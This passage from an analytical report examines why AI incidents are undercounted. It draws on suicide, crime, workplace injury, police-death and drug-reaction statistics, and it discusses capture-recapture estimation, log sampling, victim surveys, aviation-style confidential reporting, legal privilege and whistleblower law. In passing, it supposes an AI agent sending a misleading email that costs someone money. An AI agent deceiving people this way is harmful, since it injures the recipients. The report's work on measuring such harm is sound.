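Suicides are counted in deaths, but AI incidents have no equally obvious unit. In an invented example, a flaw makes a chatbot give a dangerous answer in one of every 1,000 relevant conversations, and 10 million such conversations take place before the developer fixes it. The 10,000 dangerous answers reach 8,000 people, of whom 50 are harmed and two appear in the news. A researcher could correctly report one flaw, two publicised cases, 50 people harmed or 10,000 dangerous answers.

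Sidhu and colleagues list what to count as one incident among the field's open problems, along with when an incident begins and ends. *Whose Risks Count?* treats a harmful event or continuing episode as one incident, including any later lawsuits and investigations. Mengesha and colleagues use software to estimate how many harms each database entry contains, because some entries cover hundreds and others only one. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* warns that its totals do not show how many separate failures occurred, because a single product can generate many incidents. A reader who compares totals from the last three studies could mistake a difference in counting rules for a difference in harm.

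The comparison also fails on the denominator. Suicide rates use the population, which governments count or estimate regularly. An AI incident rate could use people, conversations or automated decisions, but Mengesha and colleagues found that for most harms these figures do not exist or are not public. They could not classify the trend in cyberattacks or deepfake scams. They could classify the trend in voice-cloning fraud only by using the number of people who might be targeted, because nobody knows how many people the fraudsters approached.

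For chatbots, this is partly another problem of access, since a developer knows how many conversations its system handles. Until developers publish these figures, researchers have to use substitutes. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests choosing a different substitute for each kind of harm. A poor one can create a false trend even when the incident count is accurate.

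### Errors that raise the count

Suicide statistics contain some wrong entries, but a working death register should not list the same person twice. AI incident databases can list one event repeatedly, and they include composite stories about general patterns.

*Whose Risks Count?* gives a rough idea of how much double counting affects the OECD's monitor. The researchers took the monitor's entries up to September, kept those in which an AI system had contributed to actual harm, and merged the duplicates. After they excluded incidents already in two other public databases, 6,129 remained. That is a third fewer than the 9,218 that the monitor listed in the spring, even though it had grown in the meantime. Some of the reduction comes from excluding incidents in the other databases rather than from merging duplicates.

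Publicity increases these errors. A famous company or a shocking story attracts follow-up articles, and growing public interest can prompt people to report older cases. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* therefore uses Google search trends to help distinguish a rise in attention from a rise in harm.

Duplicates do not make up for missing cases, because the two errors affect different kinds of harm. Suppose a database records 10 well-publicised events three times each and only 5 of 100 private events, once each. It then holds 35 entries for 110 events, which is still far too few. The well-publicised cases account for 86% of the entries but only 9% of the events. The total could be a valid lower limit, as Mengesha and colleagues argue, even though the database badly misrepresents which harms are common.

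### Is it fair to compare families with companies?

Some people will object to comparing bereaved families with technology companies. A family that hopes for a different verdict is usually protecting the dead person's memory and its own privacy, whereas a company may be protecting its revenue and can often fix the problem it is hiding. An unreported flaw may also go on harming people who use the same product, while an unrecorded suicide makes prevention planning a little less accurate.

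The comparison concerns how suicides and AI incidents are recorded. To understand why a total is too low, a statistician has to ask who knew about each event, who decided what to write down, and what they risked by writing something else. Those questions apply to both a grieving parent and a company lawyer, and a statistician can answer them without judging whether either behaved well.

That answer is convincing only if people use the comparison for this purpose. The comparison doesn't entitle companies to the discretion that a considerate official might show a family, and it doesn't justify putting families under pressure that is appropriate for companies. Using the word "stigma" for a company's fear of bad publicity blurs the difference between companies and families, because a company can weigh that publicity as a business cost.

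### Crimes, workplace injuries and deaths caused by police

For harms that people deliberately inflict on others with AI, crime statistics are a closer model than suicide statistics. Offenders hide, victims may be embarrassed and the police learn of only some cases. Besides police records, the United States has the National Crime Victimization Survey (NCVS), which asks people about crimes whether or not they told the police. The Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Key Findings from the 2024 NCVS* shows that the police heard of almost half of violent victimisations, ranging from 73% of robberies to 24% of rapes and sexual assaults.

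Reporting of AI harms may vary as widely. A politician can denounce a deepfake in public, while the target of a sexual deepfake may tell nobody. But a victim survey can count AI harms only if victims know AI was involved, and someone deceived by a cloned voice may not know. Crime is also a poor model for the actions of AI agents. Lemieux and Abouzeid, who apply criminology to AI agents, avoid calling what they do crimes because the word implies intent and guilt that the systems do not have.

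The employer's position in reporting workplace injuries is the best match for the AI developer's. An employer controls the site, may face compensation claims and has a legal duty to report. Britain's regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), checks employers' reports against a survey of workers. According to HSE, employers reported 59,219 non-fatal injuries in 2024/25, while the estimate from the survey was 680,000.

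Those totals make employers look worse at reporting than they are, because employers have to report only certain injuries, mainly those that keep someone off work for more than seven days. The survey found 124,000 injuries with absences that long, and employers' reports equal 48% of that number. HSE estimates that employers report about half of the injuries they should, but that the authorities learn of almost all fatal workplace injuries. A reporting law for AI may likewise work much better for deaths that occur in plain sight than for less visible harm, though developers may not learn of every death.

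Workers also leave injuries unreported. *Underreporting of workers' injuries or illnesses and contributing factors* (Kyung, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 20 American studies in which between 20% and 91% of workers had not reported an injury or illness to managers or to a compensation scheme. The range is wide partly because the studies covered different injuries and periods, from back pain over three months to any injury in a whole career. Workers' reasons included fear, the effort of reporting, not knowing how, and a belief that injuries were part of the job. That last reason is unlikely to explain why a family conceals a suicide, but it may be common among AI users, who may see a chatbot's mistakes as normal and not worth reporting.

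The workplace model has limits as well. Injured workers generally know that they were hurt and who employs them, and statisticians know roughly how many people have jobs, so HSE can publish a rate of 2,070 injuries per 100,000 workers. Independent records may also exist. *Under-reporting of non-fatal occupational injuries* (Kreshpaj, Bodin and colleagues, 2021) compared Sweden's national injury register with an insurance company's files. Even so, measuring the shortfall is difficult. In the United States, early research by the Bureau of Labor Statistics confirmed that its survey of employers missed injuries but could not establish how many.

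Deaths caused by police are the closest precedent for cases where the responsible organisation also supplies the evidence. *Fatal police violence by race and state in the USA, 1980–2019* (2021) estimates that American death statistics missed 55.5% of these deaths between 1980 and 2018. It notes a potential conflict of interest, because the state whose officers caused the death also records it. The people who certify these deaths are not always independent. *Mortality Classification for Deaths With Nonfirearm Force by Police, 2012-2021* reports that coroners in many areas can overrule the pathologist, and that some pathologists have described a coroner changing their finding from homicide to accident.

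Feldman, Gruskin and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying underreporting of law-enforcement-related deaths in United States vital statistics*, compared death certificates for 2015 with a list *The Guardian* had compiled from news reports. They estimated that police caused 1,166 deaths that year, of which the newspaper's list identified 93.1% and the official statistics 44.9%. Most of the official errors arose because the certifier had not mentioned the police on the certificate. A certifier might similarly leave out a chatbot's involvement in a death.

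The newspaper's share may be too high. The estimate assumes that a death's chance of appearing on one list did not depend on whether it was on the other, but both lists relied partly on information from the police. A death that the police kept quiet could therefore be missing from both.

AI incident databases also rely mainly on the news, but they are unlikely to come close to 93%, because few AI harms are as easy for journalists to find as a death caused by police. Such a death is a sudden event in a known place, with a body and usually a name, and local reporters look for these stories.

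## Which methods could find or recover the missing AI incidents?

Capture-recapture, which estimates a total from the overlap between two lists, is one of several ways to estimate how many AI incidents are missing. Researchers used it to estimate how many deaths American police caused in 2015 from two incomplete lists. Other remedies would change the incentives of the people who know about incidents, so that fewer go unreported.

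### Two overlapping lists

Biologists use capture-recapture to count fish or birds. They catch some, mark and release them, and later check what share of a second catch is marked. For incidents, two databases replace the two catches.

In an invented example, one database contains 100 AI incidents from a certain year and another contains 80, of which 40 are in both. The second database has therefore caught 40 of the first one's 100 incidents. If it caught the same 40% of all incidents, its 80 entries are 40% of the total, which must be 200:

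estimated total = (100 × 80) ÷ 40 = 200

The databases hold 140 different incidents between them out of an estimated total of about 200, so about 60 are missing from both. The 95% confidence interval for that total would be roughly 166 to 234, counting only the uncertainty due to chance.

Like the estimate of police deaths, this one assumes that the two lists are independent, but AI incident databases rely on the same news stories. A case that made headlines is likely to be in both, and one that only a local paper covered is likely to be in neither. This makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. Missed matches raise the estimate. If one entry describes the victim and the other describes the product, a researcher may not realise that they concern the same event.

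| Incidents found in both databases | Estimated total | Possible reason |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 200 | The databases are independent and the matching is correct |
| 64 | 125 | Both databases rely on the same news stories |
| 32 | 250 | Researchers fail to match eight of the 40 shared incidents |

Events that never became public are a bigger problem, because they have no chance of entering either database. Suppose 300 incidents happened and newspapers covered 200. If one database caught half of those 200 and the other independently caught 40%, the lists would again contain 100 and 80 incidents, with 40 in common. The estimate of 200 would be correct for the incidents in the news but would miss the other 100. Comparing two news-based databases can therefore correct for losses at the capture filter but not at the disclosure filter.

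Finding the other 100 would take a list that does not depend on journalists, which insurers could supply. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) proposes that insurers build a shared incident database that includes private data from their policyholders. A firm that wants an insurer to pay has to explain what happened, even if it would never tell a newspaper. The list would still leave out uninsured firms and most individual users. It could also lead to an overestimate if firms quietly settle the cases they claim for and so keep them out of the news.

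### Reading a random sample of logs

Researchers found hidden suicides by reopening coroners' files. Independent reviewers could look for missing AI incidents in a similar way by reading a random sample of a developer's logs, so that the company could not choose which ones they saw.

Random sampling measures common problems well but often misses rare ones. If reviewers read 3,000 randomly chosen conversations and find no incident, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 conversations contains one. But a service that handles a billion conversations could still have nearly a million incidents.

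Reviewers can do better by sampling separately from the sessions that the developer's monitors flagged and the sessions they passed. In this invented example, a developer has logs of one million agent sessions:

| Sessions | Total | Read by reviewers | Incidents found | Estimated incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by monitors | 10,000 | 500 | 100 | 2,000 |
| Not flagged | 990,000 | 2,000 | 2 | 990 |

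The monitors would appear to have missed about 1,000 of some 3,000 incidents. However, the estimate of missed incidents depends on two cases, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 120 to 3,600. Narrowing that interval would mean reading many thousands more sessions. Language models could do a first reading, but they might overlook the same incidents as the monitors.

The logs must also still exist when reviewers need them. The EU AI Act requires firms to keep logs for at least six months. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, warn that this period may end before anyone recognises an attack that built up gradually. OpenAI took at least four and a half months to notice one of its own incidents. The Act also does not specify what the logs must record about an agent's use of tools, changes to its memory or work it delegates to other agents. Ezell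 and colleagues recommend that developers keep activity logs, system documentation and details of the agent's tools for investigators who request them.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) points out that the effects of an agent's actions may be invisible to the companies that run it, so even complete logs can miss harm. A log can show that an agent sent a misleading email but not that the recipient lost money. Log reviews are therefore better at finding misbehaviour and near misses than at counting harm.

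### A category for doubtful cases

Suicide statisticians can use the number of undetermined deaths as a rough check on their data, as Värnik's thresholds do. Police forces, hospitals and regulators could similarly record "possible AI involvement" when they can neither confirm it nor rule it out. Sidhu and colleagues describe a partial precedent, a classification scheme for incidents in the AI Incident Database in which editors label each technical detail "known" or "potential".

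Such a category could also bring in reports from people who are unsure. García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals*, reviewed 65 papers on why health workers do not report side effects of medicines. In 45% of the papers, some health workers were afraid of looking ridiculous for reporting only a suspicion. In 34%, some thought it nearly impossible to be certain that a particular drug was responsible. Someone who suspects a cloned voice or a chatbot's influence is in much the same position.

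The figures would need careful interpretation. Suppose two police forces each handle 1,000 frauds and confirm AI involvement in 20. One records another 180 as possible, and the other records five. The second force's data look more certain, but its officers may not have asked about AI, or may have put doubtful cases in another category, as Norwegian doctors did. A form should therefore distinguish "no sign of AI" from "not examined", and someone should regularly re-examine a sample of the possible cases so that officers do not just leave doubtful cases there.

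### Asking victims and staff

Victim surveys grew out of doubts about police figures. In 1966 a US presidential commission on crime surveyed 10,000 households and estimated that there were about three times as many burglaries as the police had recorded. The US began a regular national survey in the early 1970s, and Britain began its own in 1982.

The American survey also showed that the number of crimes people report depends heavily on the questions. In 1992 its designers introduced more detailed prompts and asked more directly about sexual violence. When they ran the old and new versions side by side, the new one recorded more than twice as many rapes. The survey returns to the same households every six months, partly because people tend to remember older crimes as more recent than they were. Interviewers can compare each new account with the previous one.

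A survey of AI harms could borrow both techniques. It should ask about the harm first, for example whether anyone had tricked the respondent into sending money, and only then whether AI might have been involved. It should accept "don't know" as an answer. The sample would have to be large. If 0.5% of adults had experienced a harm in the past year, a survey of 10,000 people would find about 50 of them, with a confidence interval of about 0.36% to 0.64%. As in surveys of suicide attempts, a small share of wrong answers could double the estimate.

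Anonymous surveys of AI companies' staff would reach people who know about incidents that were never disclosed outside the company. They could estimate the share of staff who know of a serious incident that their employer has not reported, and a high share would suggest that the employer's published figures are incomplete. They could not count incidents, because 200 colleagues who saw the same one would all report it, and they would miss any that nobody had noticed. An outside body would have to run the survey and avoid asking for details, since a description of an event might identify the person who gave it.

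### When asking or ordering people to report is not enough

For decades, drug regulators have asked doctors to report suspected side effects. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared official reports with the reactions found by intensive monitoring. In the median study, 94% of the reactions had never reached the reporting system.

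Some of those reactions were presumably too mild for a doctor to bother reporting, but serious ones were reported little more often. Median under-reporting was 95% in the five hospital studies of more serious reactions and 85% in 19 studies of particular serious reactions to particular drugs. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* reports that Canada's national programme received only 4% of 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction that doctors could hardly overlook, over six years. Higher reporting rates are possible, since staff at one Australian centre had reported 72% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions.

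These schemes rely largely on goodwill, so they are weaker evidence about legal duties. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* finds some evidence of low compliance even with mandatory reporting, and gives reactions to vaccines as its example. The review it cites covers drug reporting systems in general, so the claim about vaccines is thinly supported. But García-Abeijon and colleagues' findings suggest why a duty might change little:

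| Reason for not reporting | Share of papers that found it | Average share of respondents who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Not knowing what or how to report | 86% | 38% |
| Lack of time, effort or interest | 85% | 33% |
| Fear of looking foolish | 45% | 27% |
| No reporting form to hand | 34% | 37% |
| Fear of a lawsuit | 29% | 20% |

Training and an easy reporting form are the remedies for most of these obstacles, and legal protection would remove only the last. AI users probably resemble these health workers more than AI developers do, because developers have lawyers to tell them what to report.

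Companies have evaded reporting duties in other ways. When American safety regulators were vague about which documents on defects carmakers had to hand over, manufacturers denied that defects existed or that they affected safety, as Wei and Heim recount in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. One manufacturer later recalled vehicles for the problem it had denied. *Why are there deadly drugs?* describes documented cases in which drug companies reported reactions to the regulator but disguised their nature.

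Legal duties to report can still work. Wei and Heim cite Kesari (2023), who studied American laws that require companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general. Identity theft complaints fell by 10.1% on average, possibly because firms became more careful. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there did not report breaches even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

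Mandatory reporting for AI would therefore need a definition without such gaps, and someone outside the company who might notice an omission. Current American laws are weak on both. A duty to report only severe harm would also leave out most of the useful evidence. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none.

Several recent proposals combine mandatory and voluntary reporting. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, would start by requiring developers to report a few severe events, and let users and other firms report anything else. The Future Society, a non-profit, suggests a similar division in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025). Reporting would be mandatory for deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and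 threats involving weapons of mass destruction, and voluntary for near misses. Robusto (2025), in *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database*, instead asks Congress for a national hub that relies on voluntary reports alone.

### Why pilots report their own mistakes

In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach other airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a confidential reporting scheme the next year and soon handed it to NASA, because pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences.

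The Aviation Safety Reporting System has since received more than two million reports. NASA removes names before sharing the information, and the FAA cannot normally use a report to punish anyone. A pilot who files a report within ten days of an unintentional violation can usually also avoid a fine or suspension, even if the FAA learns of the violation another way. These protections do not cover accidents or crimes.

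Since November 2015, EU Regulation 376/2014 has required pilots, engineers and air traffic controllers to report certain kinds of safety occurrence within 72 hours. Governments must generally not take action over an unintentional breach that they learned about only from the report, and employers must not punish the person who filed it. These protections do not apply if the person acted wilfully or showed a severe disregard for an obvious risk.

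These schemes have given airlines and regulators information they could not get elsewhere, but they are less useful for counting. Pilots choose which events to report to NASA, so its two million reports cannot be used to estimate how often each kind of event occurs. If a similar scheme for AI succeeded, its total would rise as trust grew, much as recorded suicides may rise after a country repeals a law against attempted suicide.

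The scheme is also hard to copy. NASA runs a similar confidential system for American railways, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought it ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that the model suits AI because developers compete fiercely and are reluctant to share technical details, harms occur in many industries, and there are hardly any unions to help run such a scheme, as unions do for one of the FAA's other programmes.

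Pilots get protection from the authority that licenses them, but AI engineers have no licence to lose and are more likely to fear their employer. An AI version of the scheme would therefore need to resemble the European rule on employers more than the American one on fines. Trout and colleagues propose an anonymised database at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sets technical standards and does not regulate AI companies. This would provide a neutral host but would not by itself protect engineers from retaliation at work.

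### Keeping safety reports out of court

Legal privilege would address a company's fear that claimants will use its own analysis against it. In a survey of healthcare providers cited by Wei and Heim, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to submit incident reports if the reports were protected from legal discovery. Actual reporting might rise by less than these stated intentions suggest.

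American hospitals already have a privilege of this kind. Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, they can send analyses of errors to approved patient safety organisations without making them available to people who sue. The privilege does not cover the patient's medical record. An AI law could similarly protect the engineers' account of why a chatbot failed, but not the conversation itself.

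The privilege would need firm limits, because a company could otherwise label every awkward document a safety report. But having no privilege also has a drawback. Wei and Heim cite cybersecurity research suggesting that firms worried about lawsuits may deliberately keep fewer records. McGregor wants a "blameless safety culture" like aviation's, and a privilege would at least let companies write their analysis down.

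### Protecting employees who speak out

Whistleblower protection is for incidents that a company has decided not to disclose. The OpenAI employees who described pressure to keep quiet about the German wiki spoke anonymously, and a law against retaliation might have let them use their names.

How much whistleblowing can reveal depends heavily on what the law covers. The California Report notes that many existing protections apply only to reports of illegal conduct, but a developer could release a dangerous model in breach of its own safety policy without breaking any law. It also asks whether contractors should be covered. California's SB 53, which followed in September 2025, protects employees responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks when they report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act. An engineer on another team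 who noticed thousands of posts on an obscure wiki might not qualify, either by job or by what they reported. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in May 2025, would protect a wider group, including contractors.

Even a generous whistleblower law would reveal individual cases, not a count of all incidents. People rarely risk a career over a minor incident, so the cases that emerged would be the most serious ones, or those in which the company had treated its staff worst. Statistically, they would mainly be useful for checking companies' own reports. If whistleblowers kept revealing incidents that were missing from a company's reports, its totals could not be trusted.

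### Would protection let companies off?

Critics of these protections can argue that a privilege might deny a family suing over a death the documents it needs. Companies already use confidential settlements and court orders to keep product defects from the public. Wei and Heim acknowledge that a scheme designed for learning has to reassure the people who report, while one designed for accountability has to be able to punish them. They conclude that pursuing both aims could require separate systems.

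Gailmard and colleagues answer the objection by attaching conditions to their safe harbour. It would shield a company from punitive enforcement only if the company reported promptly and openly and there had been no wilful negligence or misconduct. Protection from a regulator's penalties also need not stop victims from suing for compensation.

Some people in the industry worry instead that reporting would expose companies to more lawsuits. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, told Bloomberg Government that a proposal which opened up litigation would be unlikely to succeed. Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society replied that taking part would reduce the legal risk, because a company that had learned from reported incidents and made improvements could show that it had acted reasonably. That is true if the company fixed the problem, but if it knew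 about a flaw and left it in place, the same records would rightly help the claimant.

The case for protection is strongest for individual employees and for companies that come forward first, and weakest for a company that wants immunity from claims by the people it has harmed. The European aviation rule suggests how to separate these cases, since it protects a person only over breaches that the authorities would not otherwise have known about. A similar rule for AI developers would have protected OpenAI only if it reported the wiki posts before Nightingale exposed them.
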